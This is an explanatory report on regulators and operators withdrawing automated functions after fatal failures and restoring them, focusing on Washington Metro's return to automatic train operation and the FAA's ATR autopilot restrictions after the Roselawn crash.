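# Withdrawing automation after a fatal failure, and what it takes to bring it back

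## What does withdrawing automation mean, and who decides when it returns?

When an automated system kills or injures someone, or comes close to it, the operator or a regulator may switch it off, restrict it or take it out of service. Someone must then decide whether it can return. Railways, airlines, hospitals and robotaxi companies have all faced that decision, and the time they took has varied widely. On 9 December 1994, after a fatal crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, restricted the autopilot on ATR-42 and ATR-72 regional turboprops and barred the planes from forecast or reported icing. It eased those limits 33 days later, on 11 January 1995, under conditions set out in *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1995). Washington's Metro stopped driving its trains automatically after a fatal collision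 in 2009 and resumed on 15 December 2024, more than fifteen years later, according to *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) in the railway magazine Trains.

In this report, *withdrawal* means switching off, limiting or taking out of service an automated function that people were already using, whether a regulator orders it or the operator chooses it. *Reinstatement* means returning that function to ordinary use, in full or with limits. A test flight without passengers does not count as reinstatement because it is not ordinary use.

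A *mode* is one of the ways a machine can run. A Metro train has an automatic mode, in which equipment drives it from station to station, and a manual mode, in which the operator does. The *fallback* is whatever does the job while the automation is off, usually a human operator or an older system. (The rules of the California DMV, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, use "fallback" more narrowly, for the takeover in the middle of a trip when a self-driving system fails. The car can manage that one itself, by coming to a safe stop.)

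An *operating limitation* is a binding rule on when or where crews or companies may use a function. A typical one, in the ATR directive, barred crews from using the autopilot when they ran into icing by accident or met moderate or greater turbulence. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured in miles, flight hours or station stops. Ten missed stops is a much worse record over a thousand stops than over a million. A machine that is switched off gains no exposure, so it can't add to the record that might clear it for use again.

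### Four sizes of withdrawal

The broadest form of withdrawal grounds the whole machine. On 13 March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the FAA stopped all flights of the Boeing 737 MAX by US operators and in US territory. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing but not take off again. A grounded airliner has no fallback on board, so the airline must find another aircraft or cancel the flight. The order still allowed for gathering evidence, since the FAA could issue permits for flights without passengers for production tests and repairs, and experimental certificates to support the approval of design changes.

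Washington's Metro withdrew automatic driving but kept carrying passengers, with the operators already in the cabs driving by hand. This was much less disruptive than withdrawing the trains themselves, which may be one reason a withdrawal like this can last.

A function can also be withdrawn under only one operating condition. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, from running or testing its cars on the state's freeways. The department acted because of a hazard rather than a death. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that one appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The order did not apply to city streets. The ATR limits also partly fit this category, because they restricted a function (the autopilot) and banned operation in a condition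 (icing).

The fourth size is one operator's permission. A self-driving company in California needs a deployment permit, and the DMV can suspend one company's permit while a competitor with similar cars carries on. An aviation rule, by contrast, applies to an aircraft type no matter who flies it. The DMV can also suspend a permit because of a company's conduct, not just its engineering. Its rules make misrepresenting safety information a ground for immediate suspension, and a company that loses its permit that way cannot get it back with a software update alone.

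In practice, regulators have finer options than these four sizes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's current rules, which let the department shrink a company's fleet, shorten its hours, bar it from a type of road or weather, or require a human in the vehicle again when a full suspension seems more than the problem needs. A narrow withdrawal keeps most of the service running and most of the exposure accumulating, but that exposure is of the wrong kind, because another million miles on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway lane at night.

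### Ordered and voluntary withdrawal

Operators often withdraw automation before they are ordered to, or more widely than an order requires. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own 737 MAX 8s after one of them crashed, and several other airlines did the same, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. Waymo took its cars off freeways in all its markets, although the DMV's order covers only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the three freeway markets outside the state listed in Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026).

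When a regulator orders a withdrawal, it decides when automation can return, but an operator that paused voluntarily can resume without convincing anyone outside the company, unless some other rule prevents it. Waymo, for example, can return to Arizona's freeways without California's consent.

A withdrawal can also outlast the arrangements under which it began, so the people who decide on a return may have had no part in the original decision. In 2024 the Metro needed the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which did not exist when the trains switched to manual driving. WMSC's *Program Standard* (2025) records that Congress consented to the interstate compact behind the commission only in 2017.

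### The legal instruments

A *grounding order* is the bluntest of them. US law lets the FAA Administrator issue an order with immediate effect after finding an air safety emergency, as happened with the 737 MAX. The order stays in force until the FAA rescinds or modifies it, which the Administrator is to do once the prohibitions are "no longer necessary" to meet the emergency. An airline that flies anyway can lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

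An *airworthiness directive* is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive may require inspections, repairs or operating limitations. An operator can propose another fix, but may use it only if the responsible FAA manager agrees that it provides an acceptable level of safety. The FAA can replace a directive with a milder one, as it did for the ATR. It can also specify in advance a modification that ends the restrictions for any aircraft that has it.

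One instrument can follow the other. When the FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding in November 2020, it issued a directive requiring corrective action on the existing American fleet before further flight, according to its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Airlines also had to complete maintenance and new pilot training, so each aircraft returned to service only after its operator had finished the work.

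With medical devices, by contrast, the manufacturer at fault drafts the remedy and the regulator reviews it, often over several rounds. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a defect in a radiation-emitting machine, the manufacturer writes a *corrective action plan* describing how it will remove the defect, and the plan needs the FDA's approval. Rail regulators also use these plans. After finding that the Metro had put new equipment into service without proper safety checks, WMSC (2021) gave the operator 30 days to propose one.

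A *permit suspension* takes away a company's permission to operate. The California DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice, but it can suspend a permit immediately for an imminent hazard. The company may ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days if the suspension was immediate. The suspension stays in force while the company waits for the hearing, and only the department can lift it. For lesser restrictions, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

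*Concurrence* by a safety commission is the least dramatic of these instruments and can be the slowest. The WMSC is legally and financially independent of the transit authority that runs the Metro. It can restrict or suspend rail service, but for new or returning equipment it usually gives or withholds its agreement. The Metro carries out a *safety certification*, the documented process of identifying hazards and showing that it has dealt with each one before use, and the commission reviews the result. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) describes the commission's letter of 9 December 2024, which allowed automatic driving at higher speeds only on the Red Line. Minutes from the following day (WMSC, 2025) show that the review of the other lines was still going on.

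### How the burden of proof moves

Withdrawing a machine shifts the burden of proof from those who want it stopped, who had to show it was dangerous, to those who want it back, who have to show it is safe. If nobody knows what caused a failure, that is an argument for leaving the machine running before it is withdrawn and for keeping it out of use afterward.

Withdrawal can require little evidence in an emergency. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX without claiming to know why two of them had crashed, citing "some similarities" between the accidents and the "possibility of a shared cause" while it investigated further. An ordinary airworthiness directive requires more, since the agency must identify an unsafe condition and judge that other aircraft are likely to share it.

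California's rules place the second burden on the manufacturer, which must "show cause" at a hearing on an immediate suspension why the suspension should not continue. The department does not have to prove the danger again. The freeway order likewise stays in place, according to KQED, until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV had some reason to insist on this, because restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents in May 2026 had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

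This is only partly a reversal, because a company applying for its first deployment permit must also satisfy the department about risk. The burden starts with the operator, passes to the regulator while the cars are running, and returns to the operator after a withdrawal. The rules define the operator's task more exactly for first entry than for return. For first entry, California asks for a structured safety case (an organised argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. To have a restriction lifted, the company must explain how it has addressed the deficiencies and satisfy the department, but California sets no mileage requirement. The FAA's "acceptable level of safety" is not numerical either. Regulators have kept a good deal of discretion over what counts as enough, and one has to look at what they accepted in particular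 cases to see how they use it.

### Investigators and regulators

The body that investigates an accident usually isn't the one that allows automation back into service. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their causes and issues recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft or return one to service. In 1988, an ATR-42 rolled out of control near Mosinee, Wisconsin, before its crew regained control. The NTSB investigated, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a new warning in the flight manual, as the NTSB later recalled in a letter to the FAA.

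Because of this separation, a regulator need not wait for the investigator. When the FAA eased the ATR limits in January 1995, it stated that the cause of the accident was still under investigation. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows that the Ethiopian inquiry into the second crash was still open when the agency lifted the 737 MAX grounding, although the agency had reviewed the interim report. Both decisions rested on the FAA's own view of what was unsafe and whether the changes dealt with it. That question is narrower than why the accident happened, and it can be answered sooner. The risk is that investigators later find a problem the changes did not cover.

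Some systems don't separate the two jobs. The WMSC can investigate safety events on the Metro and restrict service, so it may both diagnose the problem and control when automation returns.

### Which cases have a usable record

A comparison needs cases in which somebody withdrew an automated function that was in use, and documents show what it took to bring it back or why it did not return. The Metro, the ATR, the 737 MAX, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, Uber's self-driving test cars and Cruise's driverless taxis all meet these criteria. Most of these withdrawals followed deaths, but Cruise's followed a serious injury. The Waymo freeway order followed a hazard, and several AI models were withdrawn after harms of other kinds.

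Choosing well-documented cases skews the sample. Most come from the United States, where the FAA must publish its airworthiness directives in full and the Washington commission posts its inspection reports. An operator that quietly drops or restores a feature leaves little to study, as does a company that gives up on a product, because there is no return to document. The sample therefore leans towards formal orders and completed returns, and probably makes withdrawing and restoring automation look more orderly than it usually is.

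## Why did Washington's Metro drive its trains by hand for fifteen years?

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with equipment that could drive a train between stations while the operator watched from the cab. In 2009, a failure in one layer of this equipment led to a collision, and the Metro responded by switching off a different layer, the one that drove the trains.

### How the trains drive themselves

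The lowest layer detects trains. The main line is divided into electrically separate blocks, 39 to 1,565 feet long, each of which forms a *track circuit*, according to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). A transmitter at one end of the block sends an audio-frequency signal along the rails to a receiver at the other. While the signal arrives, a relay stays up and the block counts as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, the relay drops, and the block counts as occupied. Many faults are harmless because a dead transmitter or a cut wire also stops the signal, so the block counts as occupied. A fault that keeps the relay up while a train is in the block is dangerous because the train goes undetected.

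The next layer, *automatic train protection*, uses the record of occupied blocks to set a speed limit for each train. It sends that limit through the rails as a *speed command*, but only to blocks recorded as occupied, since the others should have no trains in them. If a train receives no command, its speed limit falls to zero and it stops.

*Automatic train operation*, or ATO, does the driving. It accelerates the train, keeps it within the permitted speed and brings it to rest at the platform. For the station stop it relies on coils between the rails, starting about 2,700 feet before the centre of the platform, which update the distance left to run. (Another layer, automatic train supervision, handles routes and timetables and can also slow trains down. It matters later, because the Metro once relied on it for safety.)

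In ordinary manual mode, automatic train protection still enforces its speed limit, so a train driven by hand depends on the track circuits as much as an automatic one does.

### The collision at Fort Totten

On 17 June 2009 a Metro crew replaced a part of track circuit B2-304, a 738-foot block on the Red Line about half a mile north of Fort Totten station. To get the circuit working with the new part, the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent. At that setting the transmitter produced stray pulses, which engineers call parasitic oscillation. The pulses leaked through the equipment racks into the receiver, which treated them as the signal from the rails, so the relay stayed up, indicating an empty block, even when trains were in it. When the NTSB later tested the equipment at 30 and 60 percent, the pulses did not prevent it from detecting a train at either setting.

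For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it, without an accident. An undetected train in B2-304 also lost its speed commands, but it normally had enough momentum to roll into the next block, where a working circuit detected it again.

On the afternoon of 22 June traffic was heavy, and train 214 was moving slowly behind another train. Its operator was driving by hand because he preferred to choose his own stopping point at platforms, although the Metro expected him to use automatic mode. In block B2-304 the train lost its speed commands and stopped. Its six cars were each about 75 feet long, so the whole train could fit inside the block, and when it did, the equipment could not detect it.

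Train 112 was following in automatic mode. It stopped too, and a passenger remembered the operator announcing that there was a train ahead and they would be moving shortly. Recorded data show that train 112's speed command fell from 55 mph to zero at 4:56:41 p.m. and returned to 55 mph at 4:57:20. Because the system no longer detected train 214, it treated the track ahead as clear, and ATO accelerated train 112. It hit train 214 at about 4:58. Investigators found train 112's emergency brake button pressed in. The collision killed nine people aboard train 112, including the operator, and ambulance crews took 52 people to hospital.

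The control centre had little chance of noticing. Its software deleted a train from the screens, without any alarm, if all trace of the train vanished for 30 seconds. The programmers designed it this way because faulty circuits were creating more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. The software had an alarm for circuits that wrongly read as vacant, but it went off about 3,000 times a week.

### Switching off the layer that worked

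ATO responded as designed to the speed command it received. The failure was in train detection, and it led automatic train protection to permit 55 mph. The NTSB named the track circuit equipment as the first part of the probable cause. Train 214 supports this finding, because the same fault stopped it while a person was driving. If the operator of train 112 had been driving by hand, her console would also have shown 55 mph.

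There is a reasonable case for the switch to manual driving even though ATO was not at fault. An operator who has just stopped behind another train, and then sees her limit jump to 55 mph, may hesitate or creep forward until she can see the track, whereas ATO accelerates at once. In the summer of 2009 nobody knew how many other circuits could fail to detect a train. Manual driving put a person's judgment between the speed command and the motors, and the Metro could introduce it overnight.

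Manual driving made sense as a stopgap, but it did not fix the faulty circuits, and I would not rely heavily on a driver's eyesight as a substitute for train detection. Operators work with speed commands all day and have every reason to trust them, and a train on a curve, as at Fort Totten, may come into view late.

In September 2009, well before it finished its report, the NTSB urged the Metro to examine every train-detection circuit that might be susceptible to stray signals, remove the danger, and check the electronics periodically. Between October and December, technicians tested 1,482 circuits. They found 82 with the pattern seen at Fort Totten, in which the oscillation reached the receiver, and judged it strong enough in eight of them to need correction.

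NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the Metro's general manager, objected that the new test was to be carried out only "as directed" and that some equipment still showed the oscillation. It called on the Metro to permanently remove that whole generation of modules from service and to inspect all its audio-frequency circuits periodically, measures that passengers needed whether trains were driven by hand or automatically.

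The letter also shows that the Metro already had a test that would have caught the fault. In 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect trains, causing two near-collisions. Metro engineers found that a bad circuit could detect a simulated train at either end of the block but miss one in the middle, and they issued a bulletin requiring a check in the middle. After the Fort Totten crash, investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, and none of them knew of this requirement. Circuit B2-304 failed the middle check every time the NTSB tested it.

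### Why the pause lasted

By June 2010 the Metro had tested all the circuits with the suspect components. Finding the known fault therefore took about a year, which can't explain a fifteen-year delay. Part of the reason is probably that trains kept running under manual control, so the Metro could put off the return to automation without cancelling anything. Meanwhile, the list of things it had to prove before that return grew longer.

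Speed was one obstacle to bringing back automatic driving, as WMSC (2025), the safety commission's annual report on 2024, explains. The Metro's engineers had designed the system for up to 75 mph. After a train overran Shady Grove station in 1986, the Metro lowered the maximum to 59 mph and enforced it with automatic train supervision, which is not fail-safe. In 1996 a train hit a stopped train at Shady Grove and its operator died, and the NTSB recommended that the Metro permanently stop regulating speed this way. The commission agreed and told the Metro that it would not accept a return to automatic driving that relied on supervision. The Metro chose to return to the original design speeds, which automatic train protection enforces, and to show that its track and cars could still handle them. The return of automatic driving therefore became tied to a speed increase that had nothing to do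 with Fort Totten and needed its own proof.

The commission, which was new, audited the Metro's train control in 2021. In August 2022 it issued an order about the rooms that house the equipment and selected the return of automatic driving for "in-depth review", which meant the Metro could not use automatic driving in passenger service until the commission agreed.

Automatic door opening returned first. The equipment can open the doors on the correct side once a train has stopped in the right place. According to WMSC (2024), the Metro had not regularly used this feature since 2009. The commission agreed to its use on the Red Line in 2023 and on the other lines on 27 June 2024. The operator still closes the doors by hand.

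WMSC issued its *Audit of Automatic Train Control (ATC) and Signals Program* (2024) on 18 January 2024. According to the annual report, the audit found that maintenance staff did not share a uniform understanding of the procedures, and so did not adequately complete the inspections that keep track circuits working. The Metro was not analysing the data it had on the health of the train control system, so its engineers could not reliably tell whether the system was working as designed. Tags marking "temporary" modifications had hung in some equipment rooms for decades. The audit had found the same kind of weakness as in 2009, when a test that technicians did not know about was half of the probable cause of the accident.

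The Metro has deadlines between August 2025 and January 2028 for correcting most of these problems. The commission nevertheless let ATO return in December 2024. That decision was defensible, because poor maintenance of track circuits also endangers trains driven by hand, and keeping ATO off would not have protected anyone from it.

### Two operators who used it anyway

Every cab still had an automatic mode during this period. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) covers two operators who used it without permission.

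The first operator was driving a Silver Line train with passengers on 17 March 2023. The operator switched to ATO before Loudoun Gateway station, drove by hand for Dulles, and then switched back to ATO. At the next station, Innovation Center, the train failed to detect the coils that start the station stop and reached the platform without slowing. The operator pressed the ATO stop button and then the emergency brake. The train stopped about 114 feet past where it should have, and nobody was hurt.

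He first said he had done it out of curiosity. When investigators confronted him with recordings from his previous trip, he wrote that he had used ATO to rest his hands and had done so several times that year. Cab video showed him eating, mostly while the train drove itself. He had been paid for more than 200 hours in the preceding two weeks and had not had a day off, but investigators saw no sign of fatigue. He had become a train operator in 2007, when ATO was still allowed.

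The Metro put up notices repeating the ban, told supervisors to discuss it with every operator, and set up a report that flagged trains moving in automatic mode. A year later, on 28 March 2024, a computer specialist checking such a report during authorised ATO tests on the Silver Line noticed a train in ATO on the Yellow Line, where no tests were taking place. Its operator had taken an empty train out of Huntington and through a series of stations, pressing a button to skip each stop. The operator had also used ATO on at least four earlier days that month, sometimes in passenger service, and the reason was again curiosity. The Metro suspended the operator for 30 days and gave a final warning.

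ATO started only if the controls were in the automatic position, the train was receiving valid speed commands, and the operator pressed a start button. The Metro's investigators described these requirements as redundant protection. They protect against starting ATO by accident, but they don't stop somebody who wants to use it. The Metro had withdrawn permission to use ATO but left the function in place, without an *interlock*, a device that physically or electrically prevents an action whatever the person at the controls does.

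No controller noticed the trains running in automatic mode on any of the days in March 2024, although controllers' screens show a filled triangle on a train in automatic mode and an empty one on a train in manual mode. After the 2023 case, the Metro's own report excused the controllers because the system was not certified for ATO, so missing it was "not evidence of a deficiency". I think this is backwards, because a ban on automatic operation is exactly when someone should be watching for the filled triangle.

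The Metro had some excuse for leaving the function in place, since it needed it for tests. But a mode becomes less safe while it is banned. When the first operator tried ATO, the Metro had not tested or certified the station platforms for it, and he admitted that he reacted too slowly after so long without using it.

### What the commission accepted in December 2024

To get the commission's concurrence for the Red Line, the Metro had to write a concept of operations, describing how, where and by whom the function would be used, and analyze the hazards on that basis. Commission staff watched overnight tests and readiness demonstrations, reviewed the certification documents and the training plans for operators and controllers, and sat in on the training. These steps did not include a required number of trouble-free miles or station stops.

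When automatic train operation (ATO) came back, a person was still in charge of it. *Rail Modernization Program*, a presentation by the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, describes the international scale of train automation. Manual driving with automatic protection is grade 1 of 4, and ATO with an operator who closes the doors and handles disruptions is grade 2.

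A draft of the concept of operations in autumn 2024 listed the situations in which operators would have to drive by hand:

- when trains in both directions share one track, known as single-tracking
- in pocket tracks, yards, and between yards and terminals
- outside passenger service
- when work crews are on the track
- in severe weather and other conditions that make the rails slippery

The rules the Metro adopted let operators switch to manual driving whenever that seems safest, for instance in ice, snow or heavy rain or when something is blocking the track. The rules are stricter around track workers. WMSC's *Minutes* (2024) describe a flagger at the end of the platform before the work site, who warns each operator and tells them to drive manually until the train has passed the crew. Trains on the other lines stayed in manual mode and under 59 mph.

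### 217 overruns

Red Line trains began missing their stops almost as soon as they returned to automatic operation. An *overrun* occurs when a train passes the marker at the end of the platform, where an eight-car train should stop, and can't serve the station properly. By late January 2025 the WMSC had counted 133 overruns on the Red Line, 119 of them in automatic mode. Trains were also stopping short or entering stations above the 42 mph limit.

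WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 4 8 2025* (2025) describe the dangers of an overrun. The train may hit workers or equipment beyond the platform, passengers may be hurt getting off, and in an emergency they may not be able to get out through all the doors. By 8 April there had been 217 overruns in ATO and 21 in manual mode. The commission said that ATO was pushing this risk "in the wrong direction" and refused to allow ATO on any other line until the Metro had dealt with the hazard.

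The two totals are counts, not rates, so they depend partly on how many stops trains made in each mode. Earlier years offer a more useful comparison. The Metro expected about 360 overruns a year in ATO, while in 2023, with operators driving by hand, it reported 144 on the entire system. The projected figure was also similar to the level in 1996, before the NTSB and a federal transport research centre called for a systematic study of why ATO stopped trains so inaccurately. So the stopping problem was older than the ban. It was hidden but not fixed during fifteen years of manual driving, and certification did not reveal it, so it came to light only when ATO returned to passenger service.

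The Metro presented the same record differently. WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025) reported that trains had stopped at the marker in 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops through 3 June, and that overruns had fallen by 70% since the launch. The percentage implies roughly 230 misses, which is close to the commission's count, so the disagreement was over how to interpret the record. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), presented to the agency's board two days after the refusal, reported that no Red Line train had passed a red signal in ATO since the launch. Passing a red signal is a serious hazard of manual driving. The Metro was ready to start on the Green Line three days after getting permission.

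The overruns had different causes. Some began with the operator, who could cancel a station stop by pressing the wrong button or switch ATO off at the wrong moment. The Metro issued instructions about both buttons on 31 December and later began disabling the cancel button. The repeated overruns at Judiciary Square station were harder to explain. The Metro suspected electromagnetic interference, and the commission wanted a written assessment from the Metro and the equipment's manufacturer.

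### From refusal to approval in six weeks

After the refusal, the commission and the Metro discussed "alternative paths" to expansion, according to WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 5 13 2025* (2025). The commission asked for proof that the Metro had disabled the cancel button or had a schedule for doing so, and for a schedule for checking a software update on its newest cars. It also wanted evidence that the Metro had protections for track workers and was ready to check that staff followed the rules. The Metro also had to formalize its new ATO governance committee and have it analyze the overruns in detail.

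The commission agreed to automatic train operation on the Yellow and Green lines on 20 May, and trains there switched over on 23 May, according to WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 6 10 2025* (2025). The commission issued another letter of concurrence on 12 June.

The Metro had not explained all the overruns by then. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported in June that electrical interference was still an open question, and that officials expected to need three to six months of work and testing before rolling out changes across the system. In April the commission had objected that the Metro had not adequately identified and mitigated the hazard. In May it accepted a set of partial fixes, some of them still only scheduled, and an organisation for finding the rest. This was a weaker standard than the one it had applied in April, though not necessarily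 a wrong one, because overruns were falling and the Metro could only learn how trains stopped at other stations by running them there.

Arlington Cemetery station, on the Blue Line, had an unusually high number of overruns. On the night of 15 August, technicians reprogrammed the maximum approach speed for one platform so that automatic trains would need less distance to stop. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) records that a commission inspector watched the work.

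In December 2025, a year after ATO returned to the Red Line, overruns were still happening. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) report that the commission had required measures across the system and at particular stations, and expected the Metro to address the causes incrementally through training and changes to the cars or trackside equipment. ATO stayed in service during this work.

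## How did the autopilot return on ATR turboprops after the Roselawn crash?

An ATR-72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994. In little more than ten weeks, the FAA banned ATR turboprops from flying in icing conditions, restricted their autopilots, and then let airlines that met certain requirements drop both limits. By comparison, the Metro took fifteen years to bring back automatic driving. Investigators found no system failure that had contributed to the ATR crash. The worry was that an autopilot could hold a control steady against a growing force, without the pilots feeling it, until it suddenly switched itself off.

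### How ice moves an aileron

An aileron is a hinged panel at the rear of each wing, near the tip. When the right one goes up and the left one goes down, the aircraft rolls to the right. The ATR's ailerons have no hydraulic power, so the pilots move them by hand with the control wheel, through which they also feel the force of the air on them.

*De-icing boots* are rubber strips along the front edge of the wing that inflate to break off ice. They cope with the small droplets in most clouds. Larger drops, as in freezing drizzle, can freeze behind the boots and build a ridge across the wing ahead of the aileron. If the wing then meets the air at a steep enough angle (the *angle of attack*), the airflow separates from the surface behind the ridge. This changes the pressure on the aileron, and the air forces the panel up. Engineers call this an *aileron hinge moment reversal*, where the hinge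 moment is the turning force of the air about the hinge.

A pilot flying by hand may notice the wheel behaving oddly before this happens, but an autopilot holding the wings level applies whatever force that takes. The NTSB wrote to the FAA a week after the crash that the autopilot keeps compensating until it reaches a set limit of force or position error. It then disengages, and nothing holds the aileron in place.

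### Flight 4184

American Eagle flight 4184, operated by Simmons Airlines, was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago when controllers put it in a holding pattern at 10,000 feet. It circled for 39 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002), which answers ATR's and the French regulator's objections to the accident report. For the last 24 minutes, the crew had the flaps, the panels that add lift at low speed, extended to 15 degrees. The autopilot flew the plane as it passed in and out of freezing drizzle. The crew knew they had some ice and had the de-icing system on, but they did not know about the ridge of ice behind the de-icing boots.

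The flap setting contributed to the crash in two ways. Extending the flaps lets a wing fly at a lower angle of attack, which allows drops to freeze farther back on its upper surface. Retracting them means the wing needs a higher angle to carry the same weight. As the plane descended to 8,000 feet, a warning sounded that it was too fast for its flaps, and the crew retracted them. About a second after the flaps were fully in, the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB established from the flight recorder that the ailerons swung almost to their limit within another quarter of a second. The plane rolled 77 degrees to the right. The crew never regained control, and all 68 people aboard died.

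The autopilot's contribution is hard to determine. The recorder did not measure force on the control wheel, so nobody knows what a pilot flying by hand would have felt in the minutes before the crash. The NTSB thought keeping the autopilot off might be the most useful of the early precautions, because pilots might notice the forces changing in time. It also warned that the change could come on too quickly for a pilot flying by hand to recover.

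An earlier incident slightly supports hand-flying. In April 1991, an Air Mauritius ATR-42 was losing speed, so the crew took over before the autopilot disconnected. They still had difficulty controlling the roll, but uncommanded aileron movements are less clear in the data than in similar incidents. The NTSB attributed this to the pilots already flying by hand.

### A limit the FAA had already lifted

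The FAA had restricted an ATR autopilot before. When an ATR-42 rolled near Mosinee in December 1988, its autopilot had also disconnected as the angle of attack rose. The plane fell 600 feet before the crew recovered. The FAA then banned use of the ATR-42's autopilot in icing conditions or when freezing rain was forecast or reported.

ATR fitted *vortex generators*, small fins ahead of the ailerons that help the airflow stay attached to the wing, and the FAA accepted this design change as grounds for ending the limit on autopilot use in icing. The ATR-72, the type that crashed at Roselawn, had the fins from the start, so the FAA had never restricted its autopilot in icing.

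Four more ATR-42s rolled unexpectedly in icing between April 1991 and January 1994. ATR and the French regulator later argued that these were ordinary stalls and not *precursors*, less harmful events that signal the risk of a serious one. The NTSB replied that in every case the recorders showed ailerons moving without a command. They moved at angles of attack of 7 to 12.5 degrees, below the 15.3 degrees at which the plane's stall protection would have pushed the nose down. The board thought the incidents should have prompted more research. It made clear in 2002 that it was not accusing ATR or the French regulator of having known that the precise circumstances of Roselawn could produce a full aileron deflection.

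The FAA agreed with the French that the fins could not have worked at Roselawn because the airflow had separated right at the ailerons. If so, the agency had lifted its autopilot limit in exchange for a fix to a somewhat different fault. A design change has to match the mechanism of the failure. A ban on using the autopilot in icing is cruder, but if it had covered the ATR-72, it would have applied to flight 4184 whatever the mechanism.

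### The ban and the icing tanker

Four days after the crash, the FAA asked ATR operators to keep the autopilot off in icing and the flaps up while holding. On 7 November the NTSB called for a ban on deliberate flight in known icing until tests showed that the planes handled satisfactorily. The FAA imposed a ban on 9 December, in directive T94-25-51, and gave airlines 24 hours to put the new limits in their flight manuals. Lopez reported in the magazine Flight International that airlines moved their ATRs to warmer climates.

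Meanwhile ATR hired the US Air Force to help reproduce the ice. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, an ATR-72 flew close behind an *icing tanker*, a refuelling aircraft modified to spray supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing until it hits something. ATR and the Air Force planned the tests with the FAA, the NTSB, NASA and the French regulator.

The tanker first sprayed droplets of the sizes in Appendix C, the part of the US certification rules that defines the icing an airliner must withstand. The FAA called the results "entirely satisfactory". The tanker then sprayed larger drops, because weather evidence suggested flight 4184 had flown through them. Lopez gives their diameter as 180 microns, or 0.18 millimetres.

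With the flaps at 15 degrees, 17 minutes in the larger drops was enough for ice to form behind the boots. The tests indicated that a ridge there could disturb the airflow over the aileron once the flaps were retracted, and move the aileron without a command. The tests also revealed a useful warning sign, as large drops began to freeze on the cockpit's forward side windows within 30 seconds, which the standard droplets did not do. Pilots could see this ice at least several minutes before much had collected on the wings.

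The results showed that the forces needed to control the aircraft had stayed within regulatory limits throughout, which made it harder to understand why two qualified pilots had been unable to hold the wings level. The NTSB calculated that flight 4184 would have needed 60 pounds of force on the wheel at the start of the upset, which was also within the limits. It explained that the force had come suddenly and without warning, and that the crew had no training for it.

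More tanker flights could not easily have closed this gap. A test pilot waiting for an aileron to move is in a very different position from an airline crew beginning a routine descent, and the finding on forces covered how strong they were, not how suddenly they came on. An autopilot widens the difference because it can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. When the board asked ATR's chief test pilot whether an average airline pilot could have recovered, his answer was so ambiguous that the board later deleted its own summary of it.

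The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The NTSB noted in 1996 that in one test, ice formed behind the working part of the boots when the median drop size was only 57 microns, barely outside the certification standard. The danger therefore did not depend on freak weather. This casts some doubt on the claim by Anthony Broderick, the FAA's certification chief, who told Lopez that the new measures covered "any icing condition that would give us concern".

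### Permission with an expiry date

On 11 January 1995 the FAA replaced the ban with directive 95-02-51. An airline could now take the December limits out of its manuals, including those on the autopilot, if it met four conditions:

- It had to add ATR's new icing procedures to the flight manual.
- Its crews had to complete FAA-approved training in recognising ice on the side windows and getting out of freezing rain or drizzle.
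- It needed an FAA-approved system for supplying forecasts and reports of freezing rain and drizzle along the route and at airports.
- On the ATR-72, it had to install a modification that let crews extend the flaps above their normal speed limit in an emergency.

The last condition removed an interlock in the aircraft's computer that had kept the flaps from extending at such speeds. The FAA evidently thought a crew in trouble was better off with the option of extending them. Crews still could not fly into known or forecast freezing rain or drizzle, and the new procedures barred them from holding in icing with flaps extended.

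The FAA did not consult the public before lifting the ban. It argued that the ban was expensive for airlines, disrupted travel and undermined confidence in the aircraft, and that the tests had made it unnecessary. The pilots' union had opposed lifting the restrictions, and some Simmons pilots had refused to fly the ATR-72 after the crash. Lopez reports, however, that the union's president came to accept the new arrangement.

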